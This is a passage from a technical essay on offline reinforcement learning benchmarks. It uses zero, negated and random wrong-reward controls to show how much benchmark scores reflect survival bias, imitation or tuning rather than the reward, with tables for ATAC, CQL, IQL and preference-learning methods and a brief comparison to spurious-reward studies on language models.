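CQL's scores of 1.0 are weak evidence about the rewards, because deleting the recorded falls is enough to make CQL collapse on both datasets. The infinite scores are misleading in the other direction. The decision transformer and behaviour cloning do well on walker2d-medium-expert because they imitate good recordings, so their success isn't evidence that every surviving policy is good. ATAC trained on the same data with negated rewards, and its policy survived but scored only 72.7.

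The formal definition takes the worst case, while the score covers only three wrong rewards and the policies one algorithm found, so an estimate of the bias can be too high or too low. An untested reward might do more harm, which would make the estimate too high. Weak pessimism or unstable training makes it too low. Li and colleagues also tuned each algorithm separately for each wrong reward using the true score, which raises the estimates. They suggest looking for ways to measure the bias without running offline reinforcement learning.

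### Reporting the results side by side

Publishing the scores themselves would be more informative than compressing them into one number. The next table lists them for ATAC. For the hopper and walker2d, the true-reward scores come from the data without the recorded falls, so the two ATAC columns differ only in the reward.

| Dataset | Cloning | Zero reward | True reward | Zero minus cloning | True minus zero |
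|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 53.3 | 94.0 | 88.1 | +40.7 | −5.9 |
| walker2d-medium | 68.1 | 76.6 | 86.4 | +8.5 | +9.8 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 26.7 | 65.7 | 99.4 | +39.0 | +33.7 |
| walker2d-expert | 108.3 | 108.0 | 110.3 | −0.3 | +2.3 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 42.2 | 43.1 | 51.2 | +0.9 | +8.1 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 67.9 | 46.4 | 91.5 | −21.5 | +45.1 |

The cloning score measures how well imitation alone performs. The zero-reward score minus the cloning score measures what the algorithm adds without any information from the reward, which is mostly survival on data with a length bias. The last column measures what the reward adds. The two differences sum to the algorithm's lead over cloning.

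That lead is about 35 points on hopper-medium, and ATAC gains all of it without the reward. On halfcheetah-medium, the lead is much smaller and nearly all of it comes from the reward. On hopper-medium-replay, roughly half of the lead comes from the reward. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, ATAC without a reward does worse than imitation, so the reward has to make up that deficit before ATAC gains any lead.

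The same comparison can explain why one algorithm beats another. On halfcheetah-medium, CQL scores 57.2 and ATAC 51.2 with the true rewards, but both score about 43 when every reward is zero. CQL's advantage therefore comes from using the reward better. Ranking algorithms by their true-reward scores on hopper-medium doesn't show whether an advantage comes from better use of the reward.

These differences depend on the quality of the baselines. If the cloning model is weak, some of the apparent effect of survival may come from better imitation. This is a real possibility on hopper-medium-replay, where the decision transformer did well with zero rewards. Zero is the natural wrong reward for measuring what the true reward adds, because a negated reward misleads the learner and a random one rewards it for staying alive. But zero rewards leave surviving policies tied, so another algorithm may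 produce a different result. The negated reward is more useful as a stress test.

Computing time used to be a reasonable objection to wrong-reward tests. Li and colleagues needed about 5.5 hours for each training run, so ten runs on each of three wrong rewards would take 165 hours for one algorithm on one dataset, before any tuning. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) reports that its faster implementation of IQL trains in four minutes, though on a more powerful graphics card, and at that speed the same thirty runs take two hours.

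### Datasets for learning rewards from preferences

The problem is most serious for methods that learn a reward from human preferences, because researchers often judge the learned reward by how well a policy trained on it scores under the true reward. Shin and colleagues compared five ways of choosing which pairs of clips to show the person, using a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is AWR with the true rewards. On halfcheetah-medium, the five methods scored between 94.4 and 103.0, but AWR with zero rewards scores 95.5. On maze2d-medium, they scored between 44.4 and 86.4, while zero rewards give −11.5. Only the maze results show that the methods learned something about the task, and only those results are of much use for comparing the methods.

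Shin and colleagues therefore ran their main comparison on the D4RL tasks with a degradation of about 20% or more. This left two mazes, the traffic-merging task, a kitchen task and halfcheetah-random. Halfcheetah-random is a doubtful choice because AWR learned so little there with the true rewards.

They also designed new tasks in which the desired behaviour never appears in full in the data. One task uses 1,000 random recordings of a cart with a pole hinged to it. Every recording lasts 200 steps, even if the pole falls, so its length carries no information about the behaviour. They trained three policies on this same dataset, each with a different set of preferences. The table shows how many of the 200 steps matched the desired behaviour.

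| Desired behaviour | Recorded data | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| balance the pole | 23 | 111 |
| spin it clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| spin it counter-clockwise | 72 | 190 |

Opposite tasks on the same data provide a good built-in control. Training with zero rewards is identical for both tasks, so it can't produce a policy that spins clockwise for one and a different policy that spins counter-clockwise for the other. If a method succeeds on both, that success must come from the learned rewards.

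For their replacement for D4RL, Choi and colleagues took the main datasets from the training histories of online learners on Meta-World's robot-arm tasks. Their method inserts each new clip into a ranked list by comparing it with clips already there, so a few hundred answers imply many more comparisons. The table gives success rates in percent for policies trained with IQL, using 500 answers for each learned reward.

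| Task | True reward | Basic reward model | Transformer reward model | Ranked lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| box-close | 93.4 | 10.3 | 0.3 | 51.5 |
| button-press-topdown | 88.3 | 9.6 | 22.9 | 67.2 |
| lever-pull | 98.5 | 50.5 | 82.4 | 95.7 |
| drawer-open | 100.0 | 98.1 | 88.7 | 99.4 |
| button-press-topdown-wall | 56.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 79.1 |

On box-close, a bad reward model leads to almost total failure, so a high score there is real evidence about the reward. On drawer-open, scores barely differ between reward models, which suggests that each task in a new benchmark still needs to be checked. In the last row, the policy trained on ranked lists did better with its learned reward than with the true reward, so the true reward doesn't set an upper limit on the score.

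Whether a task is a good test of rewards seems to depend more on the recordings than on the simulator. Li and colleagues also trained IQL on box-close, using noisy recordings of a scripted policy. It succeeded 58% of the time with the true rewards and 54% with zeros. The other study used a bad learned reward instead of zeros, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, box-close looks like a poor test of rewards with Li's recordings and a good one with the other study's.

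A zero-reward score for each task, as in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), would reveal such differences.

### Exploratory data and many goals

Another way to make the reward matter is to collect data without a task in mind. Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues did this for the ExORL datasets, which they introduced in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (2022), before the survival-instinct paper. They recorded agents exploring without a task reward, then labelled the recordings with the rewards of particular tasks. Such varied data can hurt a learner with a poor reward, but this sensitivity to the reward is useful in a benchmark. When an agent can survive in many useless ways, it is hard for it to score well without using the reward.

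*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) takes a related approach with 85 reward-free datasets of robot movement, object manipulation and drawing. The learner must learn to reach any state from any other. The benchmark then tests it on five goals per task and averages the success rates. Earlier work often used D4RL's maze data to train policies that could in principle reach many goals, but tested them only on the original goal.

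Testing a policy on several goals reduces the advantage of favourable data. A policy that ignores its goal behaves the same way in all five tests, apart from their different starting points, so it can succeed only where that behaviour happens to lead to the right place. The natural equivalent of a wrong reward here would be to give the policy one goal and score it on another. OGBench also has single-task versions for ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where a wrong-reward run becomes useful again because there is only one goal.

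Park and colleagues designed their benchmark for other reasons, such as testing whether algorithms can join parts of different recordings and plan over thousands of steps. For each type of task, they also tried to include at least one on which the best current method succeeds only 20–30% of the time. That leaves room for improvement, but a task can be difficult without being sensitive to the reward. ATAC, for example, scores low on halfcheetah-random whichever reward it is trained with.

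With synthetic data, researchers control how the recordings are made, so they could record the same task twice, once with failed runs cut short and once with every run at full length. Comparing wrong-reward scores on the two versions would measure the effect of length bias. Comparing D4RL's hopper and halfcheetah doesn't isolate that effect, because the robot and its reward differ too.

### Hidden tuning and the choice of datasets

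Jackson and colleagues make a different criticism, that many papers describe their training as fully offline but choose settings by running policies in the simulator, often without reporting how many test runs they used. Published scores then depend partly on the number of tuning runs.

Their protocol trains policies with settings drawn from a fixed range, repeatedly picks eight of these policies at random, and lets a selection algorithm try them out one episode at a time. It then plots the quality of the selected policy against the number of trial episodes, so readers can see the budget behind each result.

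A wrong-reward test could use the same curve. Its start would show how well an algorithm does with a wrong reward and no feedback from the real task, the situation of a user who doesn't know the reward is wrong. Li and colleagues gave full results only for the settings they had selected.

More trial episodes don't always lead to a better choice of policy. On hopper-medium, Jackson and colleagues found a group of policies with mediocre average returns whose best episodes scored higher than those of consistently better policies. After a few trials, the selection algorithm became more likely to choose one of the mediocre policies.

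Jackson and colleagues also object that most of the methods they examined had been tested only on simulated walking robots and a robot hand. The three model-based methods they re-tested, including MOPO and MOReL, did not beat behaviour cloning on any of the six datasets outside locomotion. They attribute this partly to settings overfitted to the walking robots. Favourable data could be another reason, since survival earns so much reward on hopper and walker2d, but nobody has run a wrong-reward test to separate the two explanations.

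Such a run would need care in how it ends episodes. Earlier model-based methods used the simulator's own rule for this, and Jackson and colleagues kept it so that their results would be comparable, though they called it unrealistic. The rule gives the learner an exact definition of a fall, so the result would depend on the rule as well as on pessimism, just as it depends on recorded falls when they stay in the data.

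To broaden testing, they recommend nine datasets from locomotion, hand control, a kitchen and mazes. The three locomotion datasets, with ATAC's bias scores in parentheses, are hopper-medium (11.8), halfcheetah-medium-expert (1.7) and walker2d-medium-replay (1.7). Hopper-medium is therefore useful for studying survival and policy selection, but poorly suited to showing that an algorithm maximises return. The other two are much better for that.

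### A similar control for language models

In 2025, Shao, Li and colleagues used the same kind of control on language models in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained models on maths problems with reinforcement learning and found that random rewards gave some Qwen models a large part of the improvement that correct rewards gave. Llama and OLMo models improved much less, or not at all. *Spurious Rewards* suggested that the training strengthened useful habits the Qwen models had already learned in pretraining, such as reasoning in code. A reply by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argued that the Qwen models had probably seen some of the test problems before, and found that only accurate rewards helped reliably on newly generated problems. In both fields, tests with wrong rewards showed that much of a score came from something other than the reward. But these language models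 generated new answers during training, so they had no fixed dataset to stay within and no pessimism about leaving it. Their improvement under random rewards came from pretraining or from leaked test problems.

### The case for keeping biased benchmarks

The strongest defence of D4RL is that real recordings may be biased in similar ways, because people often cut bad runs short. Li and colleagues add that qualified people usually make the decisions in fields such as healthcare. An algorithm that exploits these biases is useful. A company that wants a robot to stay upright may not care whether the reward or the algorithm's caution keeps it upright, and a benchmark without such bias could underrate the algorithm that would work best for the company.

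The bias in D4RL's hopper data comes from a simulator rule that ends an episode when the robot falls. Someone would have to examine a hospital's records to learn whether they have a comparable bias and whether it is as strong. The records could also be biased the wrong way, for example if the patients with the longest records recovered most slowly. A pessimistic algorithm that scores well on the hopper because it favors long trajectories might then do badly on the hospital's records for the same reason.

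Dropping all of D4RL would discard useful tests, such as the mazes where AWR fails without the true rewards and halfcheetah-medium-expert, where ATAC loses half its score. Li and colleagues hope that future benchmarks will be designed specifically with or without a positive bias. Existing datasets could serve either purpose if their publishers reported zero-reward and cloning scores for several algorithms, so that users could see which kind of test each dataset provides.
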